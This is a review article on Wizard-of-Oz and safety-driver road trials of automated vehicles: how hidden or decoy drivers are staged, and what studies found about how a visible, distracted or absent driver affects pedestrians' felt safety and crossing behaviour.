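# Wizard-of-Oz and driver-present road trials of automated vehicles

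## What these trials are and why researchers use them

In an automated vehicle, a computer handles steering, speed and responses to traffic for at least part of a trip. Before such vehicles could legally or safely use the road without a driver, researchers used two substitutes to study how pedestrians, cyclists and passengers would behave around them. In a Wizard-of-Oz trial, the driver of an ordinary car hides or wears a disguise so that the car seems to drive itself. In a driver-present trial, a human supervisor rides in a working automated prototype.

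*Embodied Design Improvisation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial using a car that appeared to have nobody in the driver's seat. It had stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car" and a laser scanner on its roof, but the scanner was a prop, and a driver dressed in black sat inside a costume shaped like the car seat, steering with the bottom of the wheel. In one encounter, the car rolled up to a crosswalk at the exit of a parking lot just as a pedestrian reached it, and stopped. The pedestrian waited to see what it would do, then stepped out. The driver deliberately made the car lurch, and in the pedestrian's words, "it attempted to start, so I stopped and waited". In the end the pedestrian tried to walk around the car to avoid passing in front of it.

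This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person (the wizard) secretly does the work of a machine that participants believe is automatic. The researchers wanted to study the pedestrian's hesitation, which was real. Whether a driverless car would have caused the same hesitation depends on whether the researchers convinced the pedestrian that the car was driving itself and had the wizard drive as a computer would.

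### Levels, supervisors and measures

The usual scale of driving automation, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the computer drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such human within the conditions its designers chose, such as certain streets or weather, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), which explains the department's proposed rules, sets Level 3 as the minimum for an "autonomous test vehicle". Below that level, a person has to control the car or watch it constantly.

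The level describes the system's design, not who is in the car. A Level 4 prototype is on a supervised trial when it carries a safety driver, a person who watches the automation and takes over when needed. An intervention, also called a disengagement, is the moment the safety driver takes control. Without the safety driver, the same prototype is in driverless operation, which means automated driving on the road with no human in the vehicle able to take over. Someone may still watch from a distance, and California calls that person a remote operator.

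Level numbers in older papers may refer to a different scale. *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier scale from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, on which Level 4 was the highest level and meant full automation.

A pedestrian facing any of these vehicles has two main sources of information about it, motion cues and external displays. Motion cues are what other road users can infer from its speed, distance and braking. Sirkin and colleagues mention the way a car's nose dips as it stops and its rear squats as it pulls away. An external display, or external human-machine interface (eHMI), uses lights, text or images on the outside of the vehicle to show others what it is doing. Researchers disagree about whether pedestrians need one. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019), in *Wizards of WoZ*,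 note that many teams design such displays on the assumption that a missing driver leaves a gap in communication, while others think the car's motion may be enough.

Researchers often use two measures of crossing behaviour in these trials, critical gap and crossing onset time. The critical gap is the smallest gap before an approaching vehicle at which a pedestrian would still start to cross. Suppose a pedestrian has a critical gap of four seconds. They will step out in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h only if it is at least 33 metres away. If they need five seconds when the driver's seat looks empty, the distance grows to about 42 metres. Crossing onset time is the time from a fixed moment in the vehicle's approach, such as when it passes a mark on the kerb, until the pedestrian starts to cross.

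### From talking computers to cars

The Wizard-of-Oz method comes from research on how people talk to computers. Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, trace it to Alphonse Chapanis's communications laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where it was developed in 1975 during work on Michael Kelly's dissertation and called "experimenter in the loop". IBM gave the first public presentation of the method in 1981. John Gould and his colleagues wanted to study a typewriter that could take dictation, which no machine could do at the time. Participants spoke into a microphone, a skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and the words appeared one by one on the participant's screen.

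Another Johns Hopkins student, John F. Kelley, coined the name "Wizard of Oz". In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (2018), he recalls coining it around 1980 and being hidden from his participants by a literal curtain, like the wizard in L. Frank Baum's story. The two similar surnames have caused confusion. In *Understanding Human Behaviour in Complex Systems*, edited by de Waard, Toffetti and colleagues (2020), Bengler, Omozik and Müller credit John Kelley with inventing the method in 1975. They cite Green and Wei-Haas, who in fact give 1975 as the date of Michael Kelly's project.

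Kelley was building a calendar program that office workers could address in ordinary English. Using what he called the "OZ paradigm" in his 1984 account, he first interpreted every request himself while participants believed that a program was doing it. He then wrote a language processor based on what they had typed and stepped in only where it failed, until it ran without him. Supervised road trials resemble that middle stage because a person covers for gaps in real automation, though the safety driver is usually visible and Kelley was hidden.

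Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, of Linköping University in Sweden, made the fullest argument for the deception in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993). They argued that speakers adapt to whoever they think is listening, as adults do with children or foreigners, so recordings of people talking to each other are a poor guide to how they will talk to a computer. Recordings of people using existing programs do not help much either, because users adapt to the limits of those programs, and a designer who copies that behavior will build the same limits into the new program. The researchers therefore proposed letting people talk to something they believe is a better computer. Asking people to pretend would not work, in their view, because the features of interest, such as how often someone uses a pronoun, are largely outside conscious control.

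Both halves of the argument also apply at a crosswalk. Pedestrians may treat a computer differently from a human driver, and their behaviour around today's cautious prototypes may partly reflect the prototypes. Stepping off a kerb is also at least as hard to fake on request as choosing a pronoun. There is some evidence against the claim about pretending, however. In the laboratory study *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* (2024), participants either watched a vehicle that appeared to drive itself or could see a person with a remote control and had to imagine that the car was automated. Trust, acceptance and crossing behaviour were similar in both cases. But participants could not be run over in the laboratory, so these similar averages are weak grounds for giving up concealment on a street. The paper also includes a warning about interpreting results when the wizard simulates errors.

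Dahlbäck and colleagues also interviewed every participant afterwards, partly to find out whether the illusion had held. Questions about whether participants thought the machine (or the vehicle) was working by itself are called a belief check. Nobody in their first series suspected a simulation, but two people did in a later series of 60 dialogues, half of which were openly conducted with a human. Maintaining the illusion took a lot of work because people, unlike computers, type slowly and make small mistakes. The wizards answered from menus of prepared text, and for some applications the group ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions before it was satisfied.

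Researchers first used the method in cars to study speech systems. Manstetten (2001) put the wizard in a room next to a driving simulator, with a video picture of the driver, a sound channel and a laptop full of ready-made answers. *Das Wizard of Oz Fahrzeug* (Kiss, Schmidt and Babbel, 2006) describes a real car at Volkswagen in which the wizard sat behind a partition in the rear and could take over the steering, accelerator or brake separately. This let ordinary drivers try out assistance systems that engineers had not yet built. *The theater-system technique* (Schieben, Heesen and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to the design of highly automated vehicles. Later studies looked at people outside the car, and the method also spread beyond research laboratories. Kelley's favourite example is a supposedly automated pizza delivery truck with a human driver in a box over the passenger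 seat.

Simulating a machine is harder when driving than when typing. Bengler and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier wizards, the wizard in a car is in a feedback loop with the surrounding traffic. Gould's typist dealt with one speaker at a time, but a driving wizard has to respond as a machine would to a cyclist who is already reacting to the car.

### Why a substitute was necessary

Most researchers could not get hold of an automated car. California's first test permits, issued in September 2014, covered three companies and 29 vehicles, according to the Associated Press' *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California* (2014). In 2016, Habibovic and colleagues explained that they used wizards because automated cars were scarce and working prototypes took time and effort to develop. In 2019, Moore and colleagues reported that independent researchers still rarely had access to automated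 cars.

Access to an automated car would not have been enough, because California required companies to keep a human in the driver's seat while a computer controlled the car during testing (Associated Press, *Self-Driving Car Testing Rules Adopted by California*, 2014). A pedestrian who saw that person could reasonably assume they were driving. Sirkin and colleagues say they used the seat costume for this reason, as they wanted to remove any chance of eye contact or a wave of the hand. A real automated car could not do that under the rules at the time, but an ordinary car could, because its licensed driver was in the seat but hidden from pedestrians.

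Another reason is consistency. Automated driving software is partly probabilistic, and Bengler and colleagues observe that its behaviour varies with how it interprets a scene and with the traffic around it. If an experiment requires a car to brake at the same point for each of forty pedestrians, a trained human driver may do this more reliably than unfinished software.

### Three arrangements

In a hidden-driver set-up, the wizard is out of sight, often in a seat costume, so that the driver's seat looks empty. In a decoy-driver set-up, someone else sits in the apparent driver's seat while the wizard drives from another place. Habibovic and colleagues did this in Sweden, where drivers normally sit on the left. They fitted a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left and concealed the real one, so the person behind the dummy wheel could read a newspaper while the car approached.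 Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, illustrate these two disguises side by side as the typical forms of the technique. Supervised trials use real automation and no disguise.

| Arrangement | What is real | What is simulated | Whom a pedestrian sees at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden driver | The car, its movement, the street and the traffic | The automation, the empty seat and usually the sensors | Nobody |
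| Decoy driver | The car, its movement, the street and the traffic | The automation and the role of the person in the apparent driver's seat | Someone who seems responsible for the car but may be on the phone or reading |
| Real automation with a safety driver | The car, its sensors, the computer's driving decisions, the street and the traffic | Nothing in the driving; participants have to imagine the absence of a supervisor | The safety driver |

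These kinds of trial are not always distinct. Habibovic and colleagues also ran their Volvo with nobody behind the dummy wheel and the real driver in plain view on the right, where a Swedish pedestrian expects a passenger. In a supervised trial, other road users are dealing with a human driver for the few seconds of an intervention, so an analyst has to know when interventions happened.

### Realism and control

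Realism is how closely a trial resembles the situation it is meant to inform. Experimental control is the ability to hold everything constant except the thing under study. Virtual reality, in which a participant wears a headset and sees a computer-generated street, gives researchers a great deal of control. They can show every participant a car approaching in exactly the same way, to the centimetre, and change only the colour of a light on its bumper. They can also test gaps so short that they would be too dangerous to try with a real car.

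In a simulation or video, the participant knows the car cannot hurt them. Rasouli and Tsotsos report the usual criticism that computer simulations and traffic videos do not provide realistic conditions and so may not elicit what people do on a real road. For studies of people riding in the car, Sirkin and colleagues write that laboratory simulators struggle to reproduce rich sensory stimuli, inertial forces, changing light and weather, and unpredictable traffic. *On road Virtual Reality* makes a similar case for hidden-driver rides, in which the passenger feels the braking and the rocking over speed humps, and adds that the set-up is cheaper to maintain than a laboratory simulator.

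Street trials offer all this but are somewhat less repeatable. Habibovic and colleagues found it easy to get realistic traffic but hard to reproduce identical encounters. They also suspected that the wizard and participant adapt to each other over a session. If so, part of what looks like a pedestrian's response to automation may be a response to one driver's habits.

Both kinds of trial take place in a real setting, but a Wizard-of-Oz car only imitates automation, while a supervised prototype actually drives itself. The prototype, however, has a person in the front seat who would not be there in driverless operation. A planner who wants to know how people react to an empty seat will therefore use a Wizard-of-Oz car with the driver disguised by a costume, and one who wants to know how people react to the computer's actual braking needs the prototype.

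California has largely removed the legal obstacle. The state began approving applications for driverless testing on 2 April 2018 and approved rules for automated heavy-duty trucks in April 2026, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Researchers still simulate automated driving because they cannot make a commercial operator's car lurch at a pedestrian, and because many of the designs they want to test are not yet in any vehicle. Ergosign's *Prototyping for autonomous driving*, published in 2025, describes one such case. The design company drove 30 people through a city in a Wizard-of-Oz car to compare three versions of a windshield display that drew boxes around the objects the car had supposedly detected.

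## How a person in the driver's seat changes what pedestrians feel and do

Hidden-driver, decoy-driver and supervised trials differ in whom a pedestrian sees at the wheel. Several research teams have tested how much this matters by varying what pedestrians saw in the driver's seat while keeping the car and street the same. Participants usually said they felt less safe when the person there was distracted or missing, but they started to cross at nearly the same moment. Anyone planning or judging a trial needs to know why pedestrians' reported feelings and behavior differ, and which to rely on.

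### What pedestrians read from a driver

A driver's gaze, posture and gestures help a pedestrian at the kerb judge whether the driver has seen them and whether the car will stop. Schwartz and Gronier (2025), in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, cite a survey at zebra crossings without traffic lights in which 84% of pedestrians said they tried to make eye contact with drivers and only 4% said they made a hand gesture. Schwartz and Gronier also cite a study in which about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture when they let someone cross, and fewer than 1% flashed their headlights or sounded the horn. The main cue pedestrians get from a driver is therefore whether the driver is facing them.

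The researchers at the zebra crossings also recorded what pedestrians did. The pedestrian waited until the vehicle had stopped in 46% of observations and until it had slowed in 18%. In another 34%, the vehicle did not give way. Only 2% of pedestrians crossed without waiting for the vehicle to react. So people who said they looked for the driver's eyes still waited for the car to slow down, and the slowing may have mattered more to them.

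Eye contact also affects drivers. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which about 68% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian who sought eye contact, compared with about 45% for one who did not. Pedestrians therefore have good reason to look at drivers, but looking at someone who is not driving does not make the car more likely to stop.

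Pedestrians can see a driver's face only at fairly close range. Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, asked 20 people in virtual reality to press a button as soon as they could tell that someone was at the wheel of an approaching car. On average they pressed it when the car was 34 metres away (range 10 to 75 metres), a distance a car travelling at 30 km/h covers in about four seconds. The researchers had removed the virtual cars' windows to prevent reflections, so the distance is probably shorter on a real street, and it must be shorter still for seeing a driver's eyes. Pedestrians who step out into a gap of five or six seconds have therefore often decided to cross before they can see the driver. This fits research cited by Habibovic and colleagues, in which pedestrians relied on eye contact where traffic was slow and on the car's behaviour where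 it was faster.

When the person at the wheel isn't driving, pedestrians can't use that person's behavior to predict what the car will do. A driver looking at a phone in an ordinary car may not brake, so a pedestrian is right to wait. In an automated vehicle, the computer controls the braking, so the person's posture is no guide to it. As Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues point out in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), a pedestrian may be unable to tell the two cases apart. The usual result is that the pedestrian waits unnecessarily.

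The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An occupant who looks up and smiles may persuade a pedestrian that it is safe to cross when the vehicle's sensors have not detected anyone. A hand raised during a phone call may look like a signal to stop or go ahead. Habibovic and colleagues wanted automated vehicles to show their driving mode partly so that eye contact would remain useful with cars that people drive themselves. Motion cues can also mislead, as in their example of an automated vehicle that slows before a turn and seems to be yielding to a nearby pedestrian.

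It is unclear whether people stop looking at the occupant once they know that a computer is driving. Schwartz and Gronier cite research in which pedestrians tended to stop trying to make eye contact with a passive occupant. However, some participants in the Swedish experiments said they kept watching the person at the wheel even when they knew the car was in automated mode.

### Felt safety with a distracted or absent driver

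In Gothenburg, Habibovic and colleagues varied what 13 pedestrians saw behind the Volvo's dummy steering wheel. Each pedestrian stood half a metre from the road on a dead-end street at Chalmers University of Technology and imagined a zebra crossing there. In one block, the car approached at 7 km/h without slowing, and the pedestrian turned away when crossing would have started to feel uncomfortable. In another, the pedestrian faced away until the car had stopped about two metres from the crossing, then turned round and said whether they would cross. The person behind the dummy wheel sought eye contact, talked on the phone or read a newspaper. In the last two encounters, the seat was empty.

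Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues report that all 13 pedestrians would cross after eye contact, but a majority would not when the apparent driver was inattentive or absent. This is the clearest effect of a person at the wheel in any of these experiments, but it does not show how people react to automation. The researchers had not told the pedestrians that the car might be automated, so a person reading a newspaper in a moving car looked like a careless driver. Most participants felt unsafe and did not suspect automation. Even when the seat was empty, some could not understand that the car was supposed to be driving itself.

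The researchers always put the encounter with the empty seat last, to keep the surprise from affecting the other encounters, so they could not separate the effect of the empty seat from the effect of having already met the car seven times. The participants also did not cross the road, but reported what they would have done in front of a car moving at little more than walking pace.

In a later experiment, published in 2018, the team moved to a parking garage, told participants during training that the car was sometimes in automated mode, and let them cross. Each of the 24 pedestrians walked out from behind a wall, crossed the lane to a parking meter as if to pay for a ticket, and came back. The test leader stayed on the phone with the car's driver so that the car and the pedestrian reached the corner together. When the car approached, it drove at about 12 km/h, began braking about ten metres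 before the corner and stopped about three metres from it. The wizard in the right-hand seat drove every time, so the car's motion did not depend on who seemed to be driving.

The pedestrians encountered three versions of the car. In the conventional version, the person behind the dummy wheel seemed to drive and sought eye contact. In the automated version, that person read a newspaper. The last version added an external strip of lights along the top of the windscreen that showed when the car was in automated mode, about to yield or about to start driving. After nine training encounters, each pedestrian had eight more in random order and rated each of those eight from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

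As the car approached, the median rating was 5 for the conventional car, 3 for the automated car without a display and 5 for the automated car with one. When the car was standing still, the medians were 5, 4 and 5. The differences between the automated car without a display and the other two were statistically significant. When the car drove past before the pedestrian had reached the lane, the ratings did not differ significantly.

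Habibovic and colleagues tested for significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that every rating comes from a different person, but each of the 24 people rated all three versions. A paired test would have compared each person's own ratings of the different versions. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test less sensitive, but counting several ratings by one person as if they came from several people makes it too sensitive. In their published sample schedule, one pedestrian met the standing automated car twice. A drop of two points on a five-point scale would probably still be significant in a better test, but the reported probabilities, some below 1 in 50,000, are not reliable.

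Participants mostly attributed their low ratings to the lack of communication with the driver. One said of a standing car, "I looked at the driver but it did not help." Another reported waiting until the car had completely stopped, which suggests that the newspaper changed what some people did as well as what they felt. The researchers collected ratings and comments but no crossing times, so they could not check this.

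The display brought ratings back to 5 while the newspaper was still in view. This suggests that people can tolerate an inattentive occupant if they have another way of knowing what the car will do. But the participants had learned what the lights meant in training, and the test leader had explained the idea behind them. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes a study in which untrained passers-by in a parking area met a car with a light display on its roof and were interviewed straight afterwards. Most felt safer with the manually driven car than with the seemingly automated one, whether or not the display was on, and they found the lights hard to understand. Training probably accounts for part of the difference, so the garage result applies to pedestrians who already know the signal.

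### Experiments that measured crossing

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues tested whether the crossing decision changes too. On a closed road at the edge of the Delft University of Technology campus, 24 people aged 19 to 30 encountered a white Toyota Prius in five versions. In four of them, a wizard in the passenger seat steered with a joystick. Each person had 20 encounters, in which each version approached from the left and from the right, sometimes stopping and sometimes driving on.

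The car reached 25 km/h at 70 metres and slowed to between 10 and 15 km/h at about 20 metres. Participants started with their backs to the road, turned round on a signal and walked towards the kerb. The ethics committees had approved the experiment on condition that nobody stepped into the road, so participants took a step forward at the first moment when they would have crossed and a step back at the last. The researchers calculated the critical gap from the step back.

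| How the car was driven | Person in the driver's seat | "Self-driving" sign | Critical gap in seconds, car from left / right | Stress from 0 to 10, car from left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controls | Attentive | None | 5.7 / 5.5 | 2.9 / 2.7 |
| Joystick | Attentive, making eye contact | None | 7.4 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
| Joystick | Holding up a newspaper | None | 7.6 / 7.0 | 2.8 / 2.8 |
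| Joystick | Looking away, hands off the wheel | Hood and door | 7.5 / 7.7 | 2.7 / 3.0 |
| Joystick | Looking away, hands off the wheel | Roof | 7.2 / 7.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

The car with ordinary controls had a shorter time gap because it was faster, not because of the person in it. The wizard found it hard to change speed with the joystick, so when participants stepped back, the joystick cars were travelling at about 12 km/h and the conventionally driven car at about 16 km/h. The researchers included a joystick car with an attentive driver because they had expected trouble of this kind. It allows a fair comparison, since the four joystick versions moved alike and differed only in the apparent driver and the signs.

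Critical gap did not differ significantly among those four versions. With the newspaper, the average gap was about 0.2 seconds longer than with the attentive driver when the car came from the left, and about 0.4 seconds shorter when it came from the right. Stress was low in every version, averaging 2.7 overall, and did not differ significantly either.

The measurements were also fairly rough. The team measured the distance at the step back both from video, using orange cones as markers, and from GPS. The GPS distances were about 2 to 7 metres longer, depending on the version and the direction. By either method, the joystick versions differed from one another by less than 3 metres, so measurement error could have hidden a small effect of the newspaper.

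Participants' answers depended on how the researchers asked. After each encounter, the experimenter asked which factors they had taken into account before stepping back. Of the 736 factors they named, 240 concerned the car's speed, 204 its distance, and only 28 eye contact or its absence. In the newspaper encounters, 33 of 141 factors concerned the newspaper. In a final questionnaire, the researchers asked directly whether the driver's other activity had influenced them. Of the 20 participants who had noticed it, 19 said it had. Six said they had stepped back earlier, five that they had been more hesitant or careful, and three that they would have liked eye contact. One had let the car come closer because he assumed that a self-driving car would always yield. Opposite reactions like these can partly cancel out in an average.

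At a test site, Faas, Stange and Baumann measured how 65 people felt and when they started to cross as a Wizard-of-Oz car approached a pedestrian crossing. The car had an attentive driver, a distracted driver or a tinted windscreen that hid the driver. When it had no external display, people felt significantly less safe with the distracted driver or the tinted windscreen than with the attentive driver. When a display showed that the car was in automated mode, the driver's state made no difference to their ratings. The time at which people started to cross did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. Faas worked for Mercedes-Benz during most of the research.

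Pedestrians felt less safe both when the driver was distracted and when a tinted windscreen hid the driver. They therefore seem to feel uneasy when they can't see that the driver is paying attention, even if they see nothing alarming. The setting may have limited the effect on crossing, since people at a marked pedestrian crossing expect a car to give way.

In a study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, 20 participants walked across a virtual one-way street. One car passed, and a second followed at 30 km/h, either 3.5 or 5.5 seconds behind. The second car stopped for the pedestrian in half the trials. Its driver looked straight ahead, looked at a phone or was absent. Each participant had 108 trials, and the researchers measured how long after the first car passed the participant began to cross.

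The driver made almost no difference to the averages. Participants crossed in 85% of trials with an attentive driver, 86% with a distracted one and 85% with none. Average crossing onset was 0.88 seconds with an attentive driver, 0.87 with a distracted driver and 0.82 with nobody in the car, and these differences were not significant. In a regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once, a distracted driver did delay crossing by about 0.07 seconds, but this effect was only just significant. A car at 30 km/h travels about 60 centimetres in that time.

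Even that small effect is doubtful. In the trials where the car did not stop, the model estimates that a distracted driver made people cross slightly earlier. The model also includes each participant's ratings of risk and control for each type of driver as separate factors. Since the driver affects those ratings, the 0.07 seconds leaves out the part of the driver's influence that works through them. For a planner who wants to know how much a distracted driver delays pedestrians, the plain averages are a better guide, and they show no delay.

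Participants' safety ratings, however, differed between conditions. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant feeling safer, they gave the attentive driver 5.7, the empty seat 4.0 and the distracted driver 3.0. The statistical evidence is again weaker than reported. Twenty people rating three conditions produce 60 ratings, but the reported test implies more than 500, so the researchers appear to have counted each rating several times. The gap between 5.7 and 3.0 is still wide. People felt safer with nobody in the seat than with somebody looking at a phone, possibly because an empty seat made it clear that the car was automated.

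In a trial, a decoy driver with a newspaper may make pedestrians feel less safe than a driverless car would, so the decoy is not a neutral stand-in for an empty seat. A safety driver who watches the road looks like the attentive driver, whom participants rated safest.

### Whether road users notice the driver at all

Moore and colleagues argue in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that a car's motion may give pedestrians enough information in routine encounters. They drove a Wizard-of-Oz car that seemed driverless, with no external display, through everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised, others did not notice that the car seemed automated, and all crossed in front of it. Habibovic and colleagues cite a similar result from 67 encounters with a seemingly driverless car, in which pedestrians generally behaved as they would around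 any car unless it drove recklessly, for instance by braking late.

The behaviour of pedestrians who meet a car with no visible driver by chance is stronger evidence than that of volunteers who know they are being watched. But the fact that everyone crossed shows only that the missing driver did not stop anyone. Some may have waited a second longer or, where possible, chosen to walk behind the car.

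A driver's absence cannot affect people who do not notice it. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) tested whether 37 cyclists in Delft would notice a missing driver. Each rode a 530-metre route four times and met a Toyota Yaris that approached at about 10 km/h and stopped about 1.5 metres from the edge of the bicycle path. In half the encounters the driver wore a seat costume, which made the driver's seat look empty. The researchers told the cyclists nothing about automation and interviewed them after the fourth lap. Eleven of the 37 (30%) mentioned that the driver had been missing. Nineteen others talked about a driver but never said the seat had been empty, and seven did not mention a driver.

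After learning that the car sometimes drove itself, the cyclists rode four more laps, this time calling out whether they saw a driver. They were right in 127 of 136 encounters (93%), even though they also had to read letters off a sign on the other side of the path. So most cyclists could see whether someone was driving, but few mentioned it when nobody had asked them to look.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that, in the ten seconds before passing the car, the cyclists looked at it 27% of the time on the uninstructed laps and 45% of the time on the later laps, when they had to find the driver. On the uninstructed laps, they looked below the car while it was more than 15 metres away and at the car itself only when it was closer. On the later laps, they concentrated on the driver's place behind the windscreen. They also slowed down a little more, which the researchers thought might have helped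 them see who was at the wheel.

The 30% figure probably understates how often cyclists notice an empty driver's seat, because a cyclist may see it and not think it worth mentioning. Berge and colleagues also report that pedestrians in earlier trials noticed the missing driver in about 80% to 90% of encounters. They point out that those cars carried conspicuous signs or equipment to make the automation believable, and that Moore and colleagues themselves doubted many people would have noticed the missing driver without such props.

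People who report an empty seat may also have failed to see a driver who was there. In a pedestrian study by Hensch and colleagues, discussed by the Delft team, 79% of participants correctly reported no driver when the seat was empty, but only 52% saw the driver when one was present, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. If a trial shows people only an empty seat, researchers cannot tell whether they saw that it was empty. Berge and colleagues avoided this problem by making the driver visible in half the encounters, and the cyclists missed a visible driver about as often as they reported one when none was visible.

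### Why ratings change more than crossing

One explanation is that motion cues dominate the decision to cross. In Delft, speed and distance together made up 60% of the factors participants gave for stepping back. *Blinded windows and empty driver seats* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and colleagues, 2022) also supports this explanation, with a much larger sample. In that online study, 1,260 people viewed a series of still images of an approaching car from a cyclist's point of view and said whether they would brake or keep pedalling. Each step that brought the car 0.2 seconds closer to the crossing point raised the share who would brake by 6 percentage points. Removing the driver changed that share by less than one point.

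Speed and distance determine whether a car will hit a pedestrian, while the driver's face only helps to predict whether the speed will change. Pedestrians can also see the car's motion before they can see the driver, but this cannot fully explain why the driver has only a weak effect on crossing. In the virtual street, a car 3.5 seconds away was 29 metres from the pedestrian, close enough for many participants to see the driver immediately. Yet Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no larger effect of the driver at 3.5 seconds than at 5.5 seconds, when the car was too far away for most participants to see the driver immediately.

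If pedestrians decide when to cross mainly from the car's motion, they can feel uneasy about a distracted driver and still cross on time, because the car is slowing down. Their ratings cover the whole encounter, including when they walk in front of the car and see the driver reading a newspaper. Crossing onset is a single moment, often before they have had a good look at the driver.

On this explanation, the driver should matter most when the car's motion gives pedestrians the least information, as when a car is standing still and may pull away. The garage ratings do not fit this neatly, because removing the driver's attention lowered them by two points when the car was approaching and only one when it was standing. But the researchers did not time the crossings. The experiments that measured crossing used a car that came from a distance and either slowed down or kept going. None of them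 timed a pedestrian in front of a car that creeps forward or hesitates, the situation in which Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues expect signals from the driver to matter more.

Small samples may also explain the lack of a significant difference. The Delft experiment had only 24 participants, whose average critical gaps varied from person to person by about a second and a half, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths of a second. The number of participants needed to detect such a difference depends on the trial's design and analysis.

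Larger samples do show some effects of the person at the wheel. In a second online experiment with 1,086 people, Bazilinskyy and colleagues edited the same images so that the driver either looked at the cyclist or did not. Eye contact raised the share who would keep pedalling by 8% to 11%, except in the one scene where the driver was hard to see. Blacked-out windows raised the share who would brake by about 5 points. Participants were responding to still pictures, not real traffic, but the results suggest that a visibly attentive driver has a moderate effect that a trial with two dozen people might miss.

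Sample size cannot explain all of the difference between pedestrians' ratings and their crossing behavior. Ratings changed clearly in the garage study with 24 people and in the virtual reality study with 20. Faas and colleagues found that their 65 participants changed their ratings but not when they started to cross. If crossing behavior had changed as much as ratings did, at least one of these teams should have detected it. Small samples may have hidden a modest change in crossing, but probably not a large one.

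The staging may also have kept pedestrians' behaviour steady. The cars were slow, at 7 km/h on the Gothenburg street, about 12 km/h in the garage and 25 km/h or less in Delft. There was no other traffic on the closed road, and some Delft participants said they knew that they were in no real danger and would not have to cross. Delft participants rated the experiment's realism at 6.4 out of 10 on average. Participants also met the same car repeatedly, up to 108 times in virtual reality, so they may have learned that nothing bad happened and stepped out on time whoever was at the wheel.

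But the ratings came from the same staged encounters and still changed. Staging could explain the difference only if it suppressed a change in behaviour while leaving the change in feeling alone, or even increasing it. Asking people how they feel could do that. Participants who see the driver change between trials and give a safety score each time can easily guess what the researchers are interested in. The cyclists in Delft looked at the driver far more once they had to report on him, and far more participants said the newspaper mattered when asked about it than mentioned it among their own reasons. Bazilinskyy and colleagues added questions about each image to their second online experiment, and blacked-out windows had a stronger effect than in the first.

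The evidence best supports the view that pedestrians respond mainly to the car's motion, at least when it approaches steadily and slows in good time. Their safety ratings may still matter, because a person who feels unsafe in front of every driverless car may avoid streets where such cars run, and none of these experiments could have detected that. But planners should not predict longer waits from a two-point drop in felt safety, or take an unchanged crossing time as proof that people are at ease.

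To separate the remaining explanations, a team would have to time pedestrians who do not know they are in a trial as they cross in front of a car moving at normal street speed. The team would have to vary at random whether the driver is attentive, distracted or absent, and interview pedestrians only after they have crossed. The trial would also need encounters in which it is unclear what the car will do, because pedestrians then have the most reason to look at the driver.

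## Building and driving a car that seems to have no driver

To time unsuspecting pedestrians' responses to a driver who seems attentive, distracted or absent, researchers need a car that can show any of the three while a competent person drives it. They have disguised such cars in several ways, and the choice of disguise affects what pedestrians can see, how well the hidden driver (the "wizard") can see and steer, and which roads the car can safely use.

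### Ways to hide the person in control

Most teams have hidden the driver in a seat costume, a shell that fits over the head and upper body and is covered to match the car's seats. The driver looks out through thin fabric or dark plastic at headrest height. Berge and colleagues list eleven pedestrian studies that used a seat costume and seven that used other methods.

With a seat costume, the wizard sits in the usual place and uses the usual controls, so the car doesn't have to be rebuilt. This makes the costume the best choice for public streets and for any trial in which the driver's seat has to look empty. It works less well at close range. Andy Schaudt, who directed a seat-costume project at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, told Vice that people who came right up to the window could see the driver's arms and legs.

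The costume is also awkward when the same participants have to meet a visible driver. The wizard must take it off for those encounters. Without it, the wizard sees better and holds the wheel differently, so the two conditions differ in more than whether the driver is visible. In Delft, the driver gripped the top of the wheel and looked at the cyclist when visible, and gripped the bottom when in costume. Berge and colleagues ordered the encounters so that the driver changed role at most twice in four laps, because encounters were only a little over two minutes apart.

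A team that wants pedestrians to see someone in the apparent driver's seat who isn't driving can use a decoy-driver car, like the Volvo that Habibovic and colleagues used in Gothenburg. The real steering wheel is on the side where local people expect the passenger. The wizard has ordinary controls and a clear view, and the decoy can do anything the experiment requires. This setup suits studies of an occupant who has handed the driving over to the computer, but it imitates driverless operation poorly because the wizard stays visible even when the decoy's seat is empty.

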